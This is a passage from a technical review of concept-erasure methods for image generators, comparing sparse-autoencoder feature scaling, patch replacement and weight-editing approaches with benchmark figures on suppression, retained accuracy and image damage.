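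SAEParate also works with coarser labels. To remove golden retrievers, Kim and colleagues marked pictures of that breed as "forget" and pictures of 13 other breeds as "retain", without naming the breeds. SAEParate removed every golden retriever, and accuracy on the other breeds was 77.2%. SAeUron removed 75% of the golden retrievers, and accuracy on the other breeds was 33.1%. SAEParate's damage to the other breeds is still substantial, but few tests use a target so similar to what the model should keep.

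For nudity, Cassano and colleagues had only two prompts to use as labels, "naked man" and "naked woman". Scaling one feature by −49 left 47 exposed body parts in the test images, and scaling two features by −600 left nine. SAeUron needed 205 features to reduce the count to 18. The large multiplier of −600 suggests that training had not concentrated nudity very well in those two features.

The extra training terms compete with reconstruction. With SAEParate, the share of variance the SAE leaves unexplained rose from 17.2% to 21.7%. If the edit adds the reconstruction error back, the larger error does no direct harm to benign images, but the edit cannot act on any part of the target that ends up in the error. When Cassano and colleagues raised the weight $\beta$ from 3 to 10, the model produced only white images.

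Neither method has yet shown the same benefit on other generators, where more suppression came with more damage. On SDXL-Turbo, SAEmnesia had a UA of 63.63% and an IRA of 45.15%, while an ordinary SAE had 13.92% and 85.55%. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium Turbo, a diffusion transformer, SAEParate raised UA from 43.3% to 71.7% but lowered retained accuracy from 70.8% to 60.3%. The classifiers were trained on another generator's images, so the absolute figures are unreliable.

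### ESSI: finding the weakest sufficient edit

Instead of training a new dictionary, Baker takes an existing one and chooses the features and the strength automatically. The method, ESSI, works on stored activations from 25 pictures of each concept and generates no further images during its search. It has four steps:

1. Mark the object. A segmentation model, SAM 3, outlines the object in each picture. A patch counts as part of the object if more than half of its pixels lie inside the outline.
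2. Rank the features. ESSI uses SAeUron's importance score but computes it only on the marked patches, so that grass and sky do not count towards "horse".
3. Choose how many to edit. A probe, which is a simple linear classifier, learns to tell object patches from background patches using only the top $k$ features. A binary search finds the smallest $k$, up to 64, at which the probe is at least 95% as accurate as one that uses every feature.
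4. Choose the strength. A second probe learns the same task from the raw activations. ESSI applies the edit to stored activations and looks for the weakest multiplier between 0 and −50 at which this probe still detects at most 5% of the object patches it detected before.

The last step repeatedly halves the range of possible multipliers. After 12 halvings, the remaining uncertainty is $50/2^{12}$, or about 0.01.

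Because the second probe reads the raw activation, it can detect parts of the object that the chosen features miss. Suppose its score on a patch is $q$, with positive scores meaning "horse", and one chosen feature contributes $t$ to that score. Scaling the feature by $s$ changes the score to $q + (s-1)t$, which reaches zero at

$$s^* = 1 - \frac{q}{t}.$$

If the probe's score is $q = 2$ and the feature contributes $t = 1.5$ of it, ablation leaves a score of 0.5 and the probe still detects a horse. Bringing the score to zero takes a multiplier of $s = -0.33$. On a patch with the same score where the feature contributes only 0.5, it takes $s = -3$. ESSI has to use one multiplier that works on 95% of the patches, so the strength depends largely on the patches where the chosen features explain the least of the object.

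Baker tested the method on the 20 UnlearnCanvas objects with SDXL-Turbo, and also searched for the best multiplier by generating and classifying images:

| Features | Strength | UA | IRA | CRA | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESSI | Automatic | 0.676 | 0.990 | 0.980 | 9.90 |
| ESSI | Searched | 0.827 | 0.995 | 0.985 | 10.43 |
| SAeUron | Automatic | 0.722 | 0.978 | 0.966 | 14.09 |
| SAeUron | Searched | 0.937 | 0.983 | 0.969 | 15.09 |

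SAeUron's features suppress the target more than ESSI's but also change the images more. At the searched strengths, the target remains in 6% of images with SAeUron and 17% with ESSI, while ESSI's IRA is about one point higher.

ESSI's main advantage is that it needs less computation. Choosing features and setting the strength automatically takes about 28 trillion arithmetic operations per concept, roughly 9,000 times fewer than SAeUron's search. But ESSI's better result in the table also requires an image-based search, which reduces the difference to about eightfold.

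### Why the probe stops too early

The probe checks only one block. Later blocks still receive the prompt and can draw the object again, as Baker notes. The probe's task is also easier than theirs, because it only has to separate a horse from its own background. A patch counts as clean once its score falls just below zero, when plenty of information about the horse may remain.

Birds are the clearest case. Adding the bird features at the automatic multiplier's strength changed nothing in Baker's insertion test, so the multiplier was apparently zero and plain ablation was enough to pass the probe. In the finished pictures, however, the average of UA and IRA was 0.510, barely above the 0.5 of an unedited model. The searched multiplier raised it to 0.995. For the sea, the average rose from 0.500 to 0.880.

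For some objects, the automatic strength was higher than necessary. With bears, the searched multiplier reduced the FID from 14.1 to 8.8 and raised the average from 0.990 to 1.000. The search strengthened edits that were too weak and relaxed others that were too strong, which helps explain why UA rose by 15 points across all objects with no loss of retained accuracy and little change in mean FID.

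Multiplying a feature also helps limit the damage, since it changes nothing on patches where the feature is off. A high IRA is also easier to reach when few of the other objects resemble the target. The rise from 0.990 to 0.995 is about five of the 950 benign images per object, which is too small to show that the searched edits do less damage.

Some objects were hard to suppress at any strength. When the target was humans, ESSI's average stayed at 0.510 even after the strength search, while SAeUron's features reached 0.869. Calibrating the strength cannot make up for features that fail to capture the target object. Researchers using ESSI must also choose which block to apply it to. In one later block, its average with searched strengths was 0.756 and its FID was 31.5.

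Baker used one random seed, and the overlap between the search and test prompts favours the searched strengths. All images came from a single denoising step. With 50 steps, the prompt could restore the object at many more points, so a probe inside one block would probably underestimate the necessary strength even more. A better check might be to run the edited activations through the rest of the denoiser and apply the probe at the end, which would still avoid generating and classifying finished images.

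### Partial suppression in language models

Using one multiplier treats all of a feature's activations alike, even though a high value may indicate the target and a low one something harmless. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026) used two language models, Gemma-2-2B and DeepSeek-R1, to test edits that account for this difference. In most cases, partial suppression removed the target concept more effectively than setting its features to zero, and preserved other behaviour better.

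Their own method estimates how likely it is that a value $x$ came from the target concept $c$:

$$\pi(x) = \frac{f_c(x)}{\sum_m f_m(x)},$$

where $f_m(x)$ describes how often the feature takes the value $x$ on concept $m$. If $x$ lies within 2.5 standard deviations of the feature's mean on the target, the method multiplies it by $1 - \pi(x)$. Suppose a fur feature takes the value 4 nine times as often on cats as on dogs. Then $\pi = 0.9$ and the edit keeps a tenth of the value. If it takes the value 1 four times as often on dogs, $\pi = 0.2$ and the edit keeps four fifths.

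This selective method worked better on SAE features than on the models' own neurons in 38 of 40 comparisons, while zeroing did so in only 19 of 40. A cleaner dictionary may therefore help little if the edit ignores how strongly the features fire.

This rule is also a poor fit for image generators, because it never scales activations below zero. Zeroing SAeUron's features barely suppressed objects, so a milder edit would remove even less. The probability $\pi(x)$ could still help decide which activations to scale negatively, because it would separate cats from dogs better than SAeUron's threshold, which is the feature's average.

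### Does an ablation survive retraining?

A calibrated edit is specific to one SAE's dictionary. An SAE trained on the same activations from another random seed learns different features, so the edit may not have an equivalent there. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this on two image recognisers, DINOv2, which was trained on images alone, and SigLIP, which was trained on images paired with text.

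Li trained five SAEs per setting and paired each sampled feature with the one in another SAE whose decoder direction matched it best overall. Li then ablated each feature of a pair separately and compared the changes in the recogniser's output, $\delta$ and $\delta'$, on the same images:

$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta \rVert^2}.$$

The ablations count as equivalent if $\epsilon$ is at most 0.25, meaning the difference between the two changes is at most half the size of the first change.

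| Recogniser and layer | Features per SAE | Equivalent pairs | Features with an equivalent in all four other SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 304 of 2,560 (12%) | 50 of 640 |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 1,057 of 2,560 (41%) | 211 of 640 |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 1,790 of 2,560 (70%) | 368 of 640 |

No pair passed when Li shuffled the matches or used SAEs with random decoder directions, so the equivalent pairs are not due to chance. Larger dictionaries may offer more specific features, but a smaller share of them appears to return after retraining. In an earlier test on layer 11 of DINOv2, 41% of pairs passed with a dictionary of 6,144 features, compared with 70% with one half that size.

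Similar directions do not guarantee similar effects. At layer 6, 208 of the 512 pairs with closely matching directions failed. At the edited layer, the relative difference between two ablations is

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho,$$

where $c$ is the cosine similarity of the decoder directions, $\rho$ is the cosine similarity of the features' activations across patches, and $r$ is the ratio of their overall strengths. Two features with identical directions and equal strength still differ by 0.4 if $\rho = 0.8$, because they fire on somewhat different patches. This quantity predicted the outcome of the full test correctly for about 99% of pairs, so a researcher can screen a retrained dictionary cheaply. Replacing one feature with a weighted mixture of many rarely rescued a failed match.

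These results come from recognisers, and ordinary SAEs may behave differently in generators. Labels might also make a dictionary more reproducible by fixing which concepts it must represent, and Li's test could check this for SAEmnesia and SAEParate. Until then, anyone who retrains an SAE should reselect the features and recalibrate the strength.

Li chose ablation because it has no strength to tune. Negative scaling would make a mismatch matter more, because if both features use the same $s$, the difference between their edits at that layer grows in proportion to $|s-1|$. At $s = -8$, the difference is nine times as large as under ablation.

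## Do replacement and weight editing do better than scaling features?

Some of these methods suppress a concept with less damage than scaling does, but none of them has removed the trade-off. Replacement overwrites the activations where the target appears with activations from elsewhere in the same image, which avoids the extreme values that scaling produces. Weight editing changes the model's parameters once, before anyone generates an image. A third group removes a direction from the model's activations, as scaling does, but chooses the direction to spare other concepts.

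### Using features only to find the target

Cassano and colleagues found that SAE features locate an object well even where scaling those features spoils the picture. They therefore use the features only as a detector. Their method, patch embedding replacement, does the following at each denoising step:

1. Encode every patch and mark those where at least one of the target's features is above its average.
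2. If desired, extend the marked area by a margin of one or more patches, called padding.
3. Overwrite each marked patch's activation with that of an unmarked patch, chosen at random from the same picture.

The method has no multiplier, so it also avoids the search over six to nine strengths per object that the scaling methods need.

Replacement changes a patch a lot. If two activations both have the usual length of about 100 and a cosine similarity of 0.5, replacing one with the other moves the patch by a distance of 100. Activations of that length can't be more than 200 apart, whereas the longest scaled activations end up at least 900 from where they started. Replacement also discards everything else in the patch, including its style. This does little harm when removing objects, because the new activation comes from a picture in the same style. Replacement would probably work poorly for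 removing styles, since a style can fill the picture and leave few clean patches to copy. If the features mark every patch, the method uses random noise instead.

Cassano and colleagues compared replacement, with a margin of one patch, with the original edit for each of four autoencoders:

| Autoencoder | Edit | UA | IRA | CRA | Artifact rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | Scaling | 87.16% | 85.57% | 74.14% | 57.0% |
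| SAeUron | Replacement | 85.37% | 81.14% | 86.55% | 16.3% |
| SAEmnesia | Scaling | 94.65% | 91.39% | 88.48% | 49.8% |
| SAEmnesia | Replacement | 91.37% | 91.92% | 97.97% | 15.5% |
| G-SAE | Fixed shift | 78.14% | 96.14% | 95.56% | 43.1% |
| G-SAE | Replacement | 94.02% | 96.11% | 95.87% | 22.5% |
| SDXL-Turbo SAE | Fixed shift | 13.92% | 85.55% | not measured | 61.0% |
| SDXL-Turbo SAE | Replacement | 14.41% | 86.06% | not measured | 8.0% |

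The artifact rate fell sharply in all four cases, though it stayed well above the 1 or 2% rate for unedited images. When raters preferred one of two edited images, they chose replacement over SAEmnesia's scaling in 885 of 927 judgements. Benign images also changed less, as their FID fell from 50.56 to 34.88 with SAeUron's features and from 40.82 to 33.35 with SAEmnesia's.

Suppression improved substantially only with G-SAE, which reached an average of 95.33% over UA, IRA and CRA. Even without a margin, when replacement acts on the same patches as the fixed shift, G-SAE's UA rises from 78% to 93%, so the shift had failed to remove objects that the features had correctly located.

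With SDXL-Turbo, replacement removed most of the artifacts but left the object recognisable in about 86% of images. Cassano and colleagues edited the block that Surkov and colleagues associate with colour and style, so other blocks may still have generated the object.

### How much of the picture to replace

Padding changes the breadth of the edit without changing anything else. One isolated detection can grow to nine patches with a margin of one, and to 25 with a margin of two. The effect depends on how well the features cover the object:

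| Padding | SAeUron UA | SAeUron CRA | SAEmnesia UA | SAEmnesia CRA | G-SAE UA | G-SAE CRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.12% | 97.95% | 77.84% | 99.28% | 93.33% | 96.95% |
| One patch | 85.37% | 86.55% | 91.37% | 97.97% | 94.02% | 95.87% |
| Two patches | 88.82% | 84.01% | 93.92% | 96.02% | 91.72% | 97.01% |

Features that detect the object better allow a narrower edit. The first patch of padding lowers style accuracy by 11 points with SAeUron's features, but by only about one point with SAEmnesia's, where it increases suppression by 14 points. With G-SAE's features it adds almost no suppression, presumably because they already mark most of the object, and a second patch lowers G-SAE's IRA from 96% to 85%.

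The choice of replacement patch involves a similar trade-off. Cassano and colleagues also tried copying the nearest unmarked patch instead of a random one. Their figures show that random replacement is better only at suppression, although they describe it as better on every measure. In one comparison, random replacement had a UA of 77.84%, an IRA of 95.73% and a CRA of 99.28%, while nearest-patch replacement had 59.51%, 96.25% and 99.45%. Patches next to the object probably still carry some information about it, so copying them changes less and removes less of that information.

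Replacing the marked patches with random noise averaged 89.86% over the three accuracies, about a point below copying random patches. That difference is small, so the argument for copying real patches depends on the artifact rate, which Cassano and colleagues do not report for the noise version.

### Where replacement fails

The gains vary widely between objects. With SAeUron's features, the artifact rate fell from 98.0% to 3.9% for birds and from 74.5% to 5.9% for bears. For dogs it fell only from 56.9% to 52.9%, a difference of about two images in 51, and for humans it stayed at 31.4%. Cassano and colleagues attribute such differences to how well the autoencoder detects each object. That is plausible, since a detector that misses part of an object leaves that part in the image, and one that marks nearly the whole image leaves little unmarked area to copy from. They do not report detection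 accuracy by object, which would test the explanation.

Removing nudity left more visible damage than removing most objects. With SAEmnesia's feature, replacement lowered the artifact rate from 98% to 39.7%.

Replacement is also no harder to get around than scaling. Cassano and colleagues used an attack that searches for five tokens to add to the start of the prompt so that the model draws the suppressed object again. With SAeUron's features, the attack reduced UA from 83.7% to 34.2% under scaling and from 84.6% to 28.3% under replacement. With SAEmnesia's, UA after the attack was 57.5% under scaling and 56.2% under replacement. If the attack makes the model draw a horse without activating the horse features, the method has nothing to replace.

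### Training one block to imitate the edit

Concept Acupuncturist keeps the scaling edit but moves it into the model's weights. Xiahou and colleagues start with 50 prompts that contain the target and a matching set that does not. They run the generator on both and record what goes into and comes out of the cross-attention block whose features best match the target. For the target prompts, they scale the chosen features, decode the result and add it to the block's input. This gives a corrected output $y$ for each input $x$. They then train the block, $f$, to minimise

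$$\frac{1}{|D_c|}\sum_{(x,\,y)\in D_c}\lVert f(x)-y\rVert^2 \;+\; \lambda\,\frac{1}{|D_{\neg c}|}\sum_{x\in D_{\neg c}}\lVert f(x)-f_0(x)\rVert^2,$$

where $D_c$ and $D_{\neg c}$ are the records from target and benign prompts, and $f_0$ is the original block. The first term teaches the block to reproduce the edit. The second penalises any change on benign prompts. The corrected outputs leave out the autoencoder's reconstruction error, so on target prompts the block also learns to drop whatever the autoencoder missed.

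The weight $\lambda$ matters most when a target prompt and a benign prompt result in the same input to the block, because the block cannot then satisfy both terms. If the input is equally common in both sets, the best compromise is to make the fraction $1/(1+\lambda)$ of the intended change. The values of $\lambda$ that worked best were 0.2 for nudity and Van Gogh's style, 1.8 for churches and 2.0 for parachutes. On such inputs, the block would therefore make 83% of the change intended for nudity but 36% of that for churches. This may partly explain why benign images changed more when the target was nudity or Van Gogh's style. Where the inputs differ, the block can learn to treat them differently, which a fixed scaling rule cannot do.

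Training uses recorded inputs and outputs, so it doesn't require running the whole generator. In one test, this cut training time from 1,250 to 670 seconds. The finished model runs at its original speed, while attaching SAeUron to SDXL-Turbo made generation 73% slower in Xiahou and colleagues' tests. Cywiński and Deja had earlier reported a 10% slowdown on an older model. Someone who downloads the edited weights also can't undo the suppression by detaching a module.

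On SDXL-Turbo, the averages over the four targets were:

| Method | Forgetting rate, 1 step | FID, 1 step | Forgetting rate, 4 steps | FID, 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 17.80% | – | 5.52% | – |
| ESD | 17.20% | 0.61 | 28.16% | 37.53 |
| UCE | 41.48% | 21.16 | 31.70% | 25.01 |
| ConceptPrune | 38.78% | 27.34 | 45.02% | 37.41 |
| SAeUron | 43.68% | 27.85 | 22.86% | 27.79 |
| Concept Acupuncturist | 80.02% | 29.84 | 69.12% | 30.52 |

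Concept Acupuncturist forgets nearly twice as much as any other method in one step, but its FID is about 2 points higher than SAeUron's and 9 points higher than UCE's. This is an improvement at these settings. However, Xiahou and colleagues tuned the strength of their method for each target and ran the others from their official implementations, so the table shows only one point on each method's trade-off between forgetting and damage. At a higher strength, UCE might forget more and also do more damage.

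The collateral damage was greater on Stable Diffusion 1.4, where Concept Acupuncturist had a forgetting rate of 95.40% and an FID of 82.29, compared with 66.20% and 65.09 for UCE. On SDXL, the method did better than ConceptPrune on both measures, with 89.20% and 43.35 against 77.90% and 197.32. Xiahou and colleagues give no artifact rate for any of these models. This gap is notable because the training targets come from the same kind of negative scaling that produced artifacts in SAeUron's images.

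### Erasing along a direction that spares other concepts

Upman and colleagues proposed CARE, which changes the direction of the edit instead of its strength. It works inside cross-attention, where each word of the prompt has a key vector, which determines which parts of the image the word affects, and a value vector, which determines what the word contributes there. CARE builds on AdaVD, which removes the target's whole direction $t$ from the values.

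CARE first records the values of a few concepts that should survive, called anchors. It then computes a new direction

$$d = \Big(\frac{1}{M}B^{\top}B + \gamma I\Big)^{-1} t,$$

where the $M$ rows of $B$ are the anchors' value vectors, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\gamma$ is a positive number that the user sets. Directions in which the anchors have large values count for less in $d$. The edit then removes the component of each value vector $v$ along $d$:

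$$v' = v - \delta\,\frac{d\cdot v}{d\cdot d}\,d.$$

The factor $\delta$ is close to zero for words that bear little resemblance to the target.

In the earlier example, the three coordinates stood for Snoopy, cartoon drawing and Mickey Mouse, with Snoopy at $(1,1,0)$ and Mickey at $(0,1,1)$. Take a single anchor, $(0,1,0)$, which stands for cartoon drawing in general, and let $\delta = 1$:

| $\gamma$ | Direction removed, rescaled | Snoopy becomes | Mickey becomes |
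|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 1) |
| 0.2 | (1, 0.17, 0) | (−0.14, 0.81, 0) | (−0.16, 0.97, 1) |
| 1 | (1, 0.5, 0) | (−0.2, 0.4, 0) | (−0.4, 0.8, 1) |
| Very large | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (−0.5, 0.5, 1) |

A very large $\gamma$ gives AdaVD's edit, which deletes Snoopy completely and damages Mickey most. When $\gamma$ is near zero, the edit removes only the part of the target that the anchors don't share. Upman and colleagues prove both limits, and also that any vector made up entirely of anchor directions stays unchanged as $\gamma$ approaches zero.

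This protection is less useful when the target is mostly made of shared material. If Snoopy were $(0.2, 1, 0)$, the gentlest edit would remove the 0.2 and leave 96% of the vector's squared length. Upman and colleagues call such a target entangled. Their example is Melania Trump, whose value vectors overlap heavily with those of other faces. Bruce Lee is their example of a separable target. They measured erasure by CLIP score, which is lower when the pictures match the target's name less well, and damage by the FID of one other celebrity:

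| $\gamma$ | Bruce Lee, CLIP score | Melania Trump, CLIP score | Tom Cruise, FID (Lee erased) | Anne Hathaway, FID (Trump erased) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 29.99 | 29.46 | 4.09 | 4.21 |
| 0.10 | 30.01 | 29.39 | 4.42 | 4.35 |
| 0.20 | 17.19 | 21.59 | 6.53 | 5.09 |
| 0.50 | 17.27 | 21.17 | 7.56 | 5.64 |
| 1.00 | 17.65 | 20.99 | 10.06 | 5.33 |
| AdaVD | 18.95 | 22.33 | 11.72 | 6.93 |

Without any edit, the scores are about 31 for Bruce Lee and 30 for Melania Trump, so $\gamma = 0.10$ erases almost nothing of either person, while 0.20 largely erases both. The change between those two values is abrupt, although Upman and colleagues describe $\gamma$ as a continuous control. Raising $\gamma$ above 0.20 slightly weakens the erasure of Bruce Lee and increases the damage to Tom Cruise. For Melania Trump, it slightly strengthens the erasure, up to 1.00. At 0.20, CARE erases both targets more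 fully than AdaVD and does less damage, so a better direction can improve both results at once.

The advantage is less consistent in the full test, which used more images. Erasing Bruce Lee still caused much less damage with CARE, and Tom Cruise's FID fell from 13.11 to 5.89. But when the target was Melania Trump, Anne Hathaway's FID rose slightly, from 6.52 to 6.85. When two characters were erased together, CARE changed the remaining characters less than AdaVD did, but it erased Mickey less completely, with a CLIP score of 22.55 instead of 19.93.

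One set of figures casts some doubt on the low FIDs. After CARE erased Snoopy, SpongeBob's CLIP score fell from 27.30 to 22.74, about half as far as Snoopy's score fell. AdaVD left it at 27.25. Yet SpongeBob's FID under CARE was only 7.42, which suggests that his pictures hardly changed. Upman and colleagues treat the CLIP scores of concepts that were not erased as secondary and do not discuss the conflict. The 22.74 may be an error in the table, since SpongeBob's score was normal when they erased Snoopy and Mickey together.

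The choice of anchors also matters. With anchors closely related to Bruce Lee, his CLIP score rose from 17.19 to 22.88 and Tom Cruise's FID rose from 6.53 to 9.98. Anchors that resemble the target protect part of it, so a user can't solve the problem of close neighbours just by listing them as anchors.

### Making the weights sparse

SPACE edits the weights that turn words into keys and values. Novello and Tonello (2026), in *EMPTY SPACE*, built it on UCE, which chooses new weights $W$ to minimise

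$$\mathcal{L}(W)=\sum_{i}\lVert Wc_i-W_0c_i^{*}\rVert^2+\lambda_1\sum_{j}\lVert Wc_j-W_0c_j\rVert^2+\lambda_2\lVert W-W_0\rVert^2 .$$

Here $W_0$ holds the original weights, $c_i$ is the text vector of a target, such as "Van Gogh", and $c_i^{*}$ is that of its substitute, such as "art". The second term protects a list of other concepts $c_j$, and the third discourages large changes in general. A single matrix formula gives the solution.

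According to Novello and Tonello, UCE works less well on large generators. The weights it edits number 19 million in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 340 million in SDXL, and it spreads many tiny changes across them. SPACE therefore adds the penalty $\lambda\sum|w|$, which drives weights to exactly zero. It repeatedly takes a small step to reduce $\mathcal{L}$ and then shrinks every weight by the rule

$$w \;\rightarrow\; \operatorname{sign}(w)\,\max(|w|-\alpha,\,0),$$

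where $\alpha$ is proportional to $\lambda$. With $\alpha = 0.02$, a weight of 0.5 becomes 0.48 and a weight of −0.01 becomes zero. After up to 1,000 rounds, 80 to 90% of the edited weights are zero.

The penalty applies to every weight, regardless of what the weight does. If a weight affects neither the targets nor the protected concepts, its best value is its original value $w_0$ shrunk towards zero by $\lambda/(2\lambda_2)$. Novello and Tonello use $\lambda_2 = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.0225$ for styles, so the edit would set every such weight with magnitude below about 0.011 to zero. Part of the edit is therefore general pruning, which can affect any concept not on the protected list.

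A sweep of $\lambda$ on Juggernaut-XL, a version of SDXL, shows the resulting trade-off. The target was nudity, and the damage measure was Kernel Inception Distance (KID), which, like FID, compares two sets of images. Novello and Tonello computed it on prompts without nudity:

| Edit | Images with nudity | KID |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78 | – |
| UCE | 55 | 0.004 |
| SPACE, $\lambda = 0.025$ | 48 | 0.004 |
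| SPACE, $\lambda = 0.028$ | 51 | 0.004 |
| SPACE, $\lambda = 0.030$ | 30 | 0.006 |
| SPACE, $\lambda = 0.032$ | 29 | 0.007 |
| SPACE, $\lambda = 0.040$ | 19 | 0.011 |

At the same KID as UCE, SPACE leaves slightly fewer nude images. Stronger erasure raises the KID, which is nearly three times as high at $\lambda = 0.040$. In a separate sweep on Van Gogh's style, too small a $\lambda$ failed to remove the style, and too large a $\lambda$ also removed other artists' styles. Strengthening the erasure term in UCE did not work, because the images stopped matching the prompt before the style disappeared.

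Even at the strength Novello and Tonello chose, removing Van Gogh's style from SDXL with SPACE also damaged neighbouring styles. After the removal, CLIP still recognised Van Gogh's style 72% of the time, while its recognition rate fell from 100% to 58% for Picasso and from 98% to 74% for Warhol. Concept Ablation, a fine-tuning method from 2023, left Van Gogh at 76%, Picasso at 82% and Warhol at 92%. By this measure, SPACE suppressed Van Gogh by four points more than Concept Ablation but left Picasso 24 points lower, which is hard to reconcile with Novello and Tonello's description of SPACE as the best trade-off. SPACE did reduce the CLIP score for Van Gogh further, from 33.81 to 30.00, compared with 31.29 for Concept Ablation.

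### Older methods on UnlearnCanvas

ESD, UCE and SalUn all date from 2023 and mainly serve as baselines now. SalUn fine-tunes only the weights that matter most to the target, which it finds from gradients. Cywiński and Deja compared SAeUron with the scores that Zhang and colleagues had published for these methods in 2024:

| Method | Styles, average | Objects, UA | Objects, IRA | Objects, CRA | Objects, average |
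|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 91.17% | 92.15% | 55.78% | 44.23% | 64.05% |
| UCE | 68.78% | 94.31% | 39.35% | 34.67% | 56.11% |
| SalUn | 90.57% | 86.91% | 96.35% | 99.59% | 94.28% |
| SAeUron, preprint | 97.85% | 84.23% | 90.05% | 76.78% | 83.69% |

For styles, scaling features beats all the older methods by a wide margin. For objects, UCE suppresses the target most often, but the classifier then recognises only 39% of the other objects. SalUn does much better than UCE or the first version of SAeUron.

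SalUn's 94.28% may overstate how well it would protect the rest of a general image generator, because during unlearning it retrains on data for concepts that should survive, and this benchmark tests those same concepts. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Compensation-free Machine Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models by Eliminating the Mutual Information*, removed Van Gogh's style with SalUn while retraining on the benchmark's 20 objects. Sandwiches and butterflies survived, but other art styles and ordinary prompts, such as one for a kitchen, gave visibly degraded pictures. These are selected examples, so they show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

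Small differences between methods also mean little here, because the same method can score very differently when different researchers test it. SAeUron's average for objects is 82.29% in Cassano and colleagues' rerun but 89.96% in the published version. Replacement with SAeUron's features averages 84.35%, which is above the rerun but below the published version. G-SAE with replacement averages 95.33%, about one point above SalUn, with an uncertainty of 1.1 points. Cassano and colleagues also took SalUn's score from the earlier benchmark and did not measure its artifact rate, so there is too little evidence to rank either method above the other.

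Results for weight edits also depend on the generator and the detector. ESD hardly changed SDXL-Turbo's one-step images, although it suppresses 92% of objects on UnlearnCanvas. On SDXL, Xiahou and colleagues report that UCE removed Van Gogh's style from 92.4% of images, while Novello and Tonello found that CLIP still recognised it in 86%. The two teams used different prompts and different tests for the style, and their results support opposite conclusions about whether UCE works on SDXL.

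### Do any of these methods escape the trade-off?

The most direct test is to vary each method's strength and compare the curves. Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues (2026) did this in *Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure*, using Stable Diffusion 1.4 and covering celebrities, art styles, nudity and intellectual property such as Mickey Mouse. They also varied the strength of rival methods that had an explicit setting for it.

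Their own method fine-tunes the same key and value weights as UCE, but stops pushing once the target has moved far enough. Let $p_e$ be the text vector of the target, $p_g$ that of a generic substitute such as "person", and $\text{sim}$ the cosine similarity. The two main terms of the loss are

$$\max\big(\text{sim}(Wp_e,\,W_0p_e)-m_{\text{push}},\;0\big)\quad\text{and}\quad \max\Big(m_{\text{pull}}-\frac{\text{sim}(Wp_e,\,W_0p_g)}{\text{sim}(W_0p_e,\,W_0p_g)},\;0\Big).$$

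The first term pushes the target away from its old representation until the similarity falls to $m_{\text{push}}$, and then becomes zero. Lowering $m_{\text{push}}$ makes the erasure stronger. The second term keeps the target from losing too much of its similarity to the substitute. With the paper's value of $m_{\text{pull}} = 0.4$, a celebrity's vector that starts with a similarity of 0.5 to "person" has to keep a similarity of at least 0.2.

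For celebrities, styles and intellectual property, no other method tested gave both stronger erasure and better preservation than the method of Chatthee and colleagues. For nudity, their method performed about as well as DUO, which trains the generator on preferences between images. These comparisons are better evidence than single rows in a table, though Chatthee and colleagues tuned the fixed settings of their own method and used the recommended settings for the others.

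Chatthee and colleagues found a better trade-off curve, but the user still has to pick a point on it with $m_{\text{push}}$. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) also leaves the user to choose a trade-off, through separate weights for removing the target, preserving generic concepts and preserving neighbours. Chatthee and colleagues also report that earlier methods can preserve everyday scenes, but that protecting close peers, such as Will Smith when the target is Barack Obama, remains unsolved. They tested such peers only for celebrities and styles, so their results for nudity and intellectual property provide little evidence about damage close to the target.

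No choice of settings lets an edit at one layer treat identical activations differently. If a target and its neighbour produce the same activation on some patch, any change to the target there also changes the neighbour. Replacement, retraining and a better direction can use only the differences that the model already represents at that layer.
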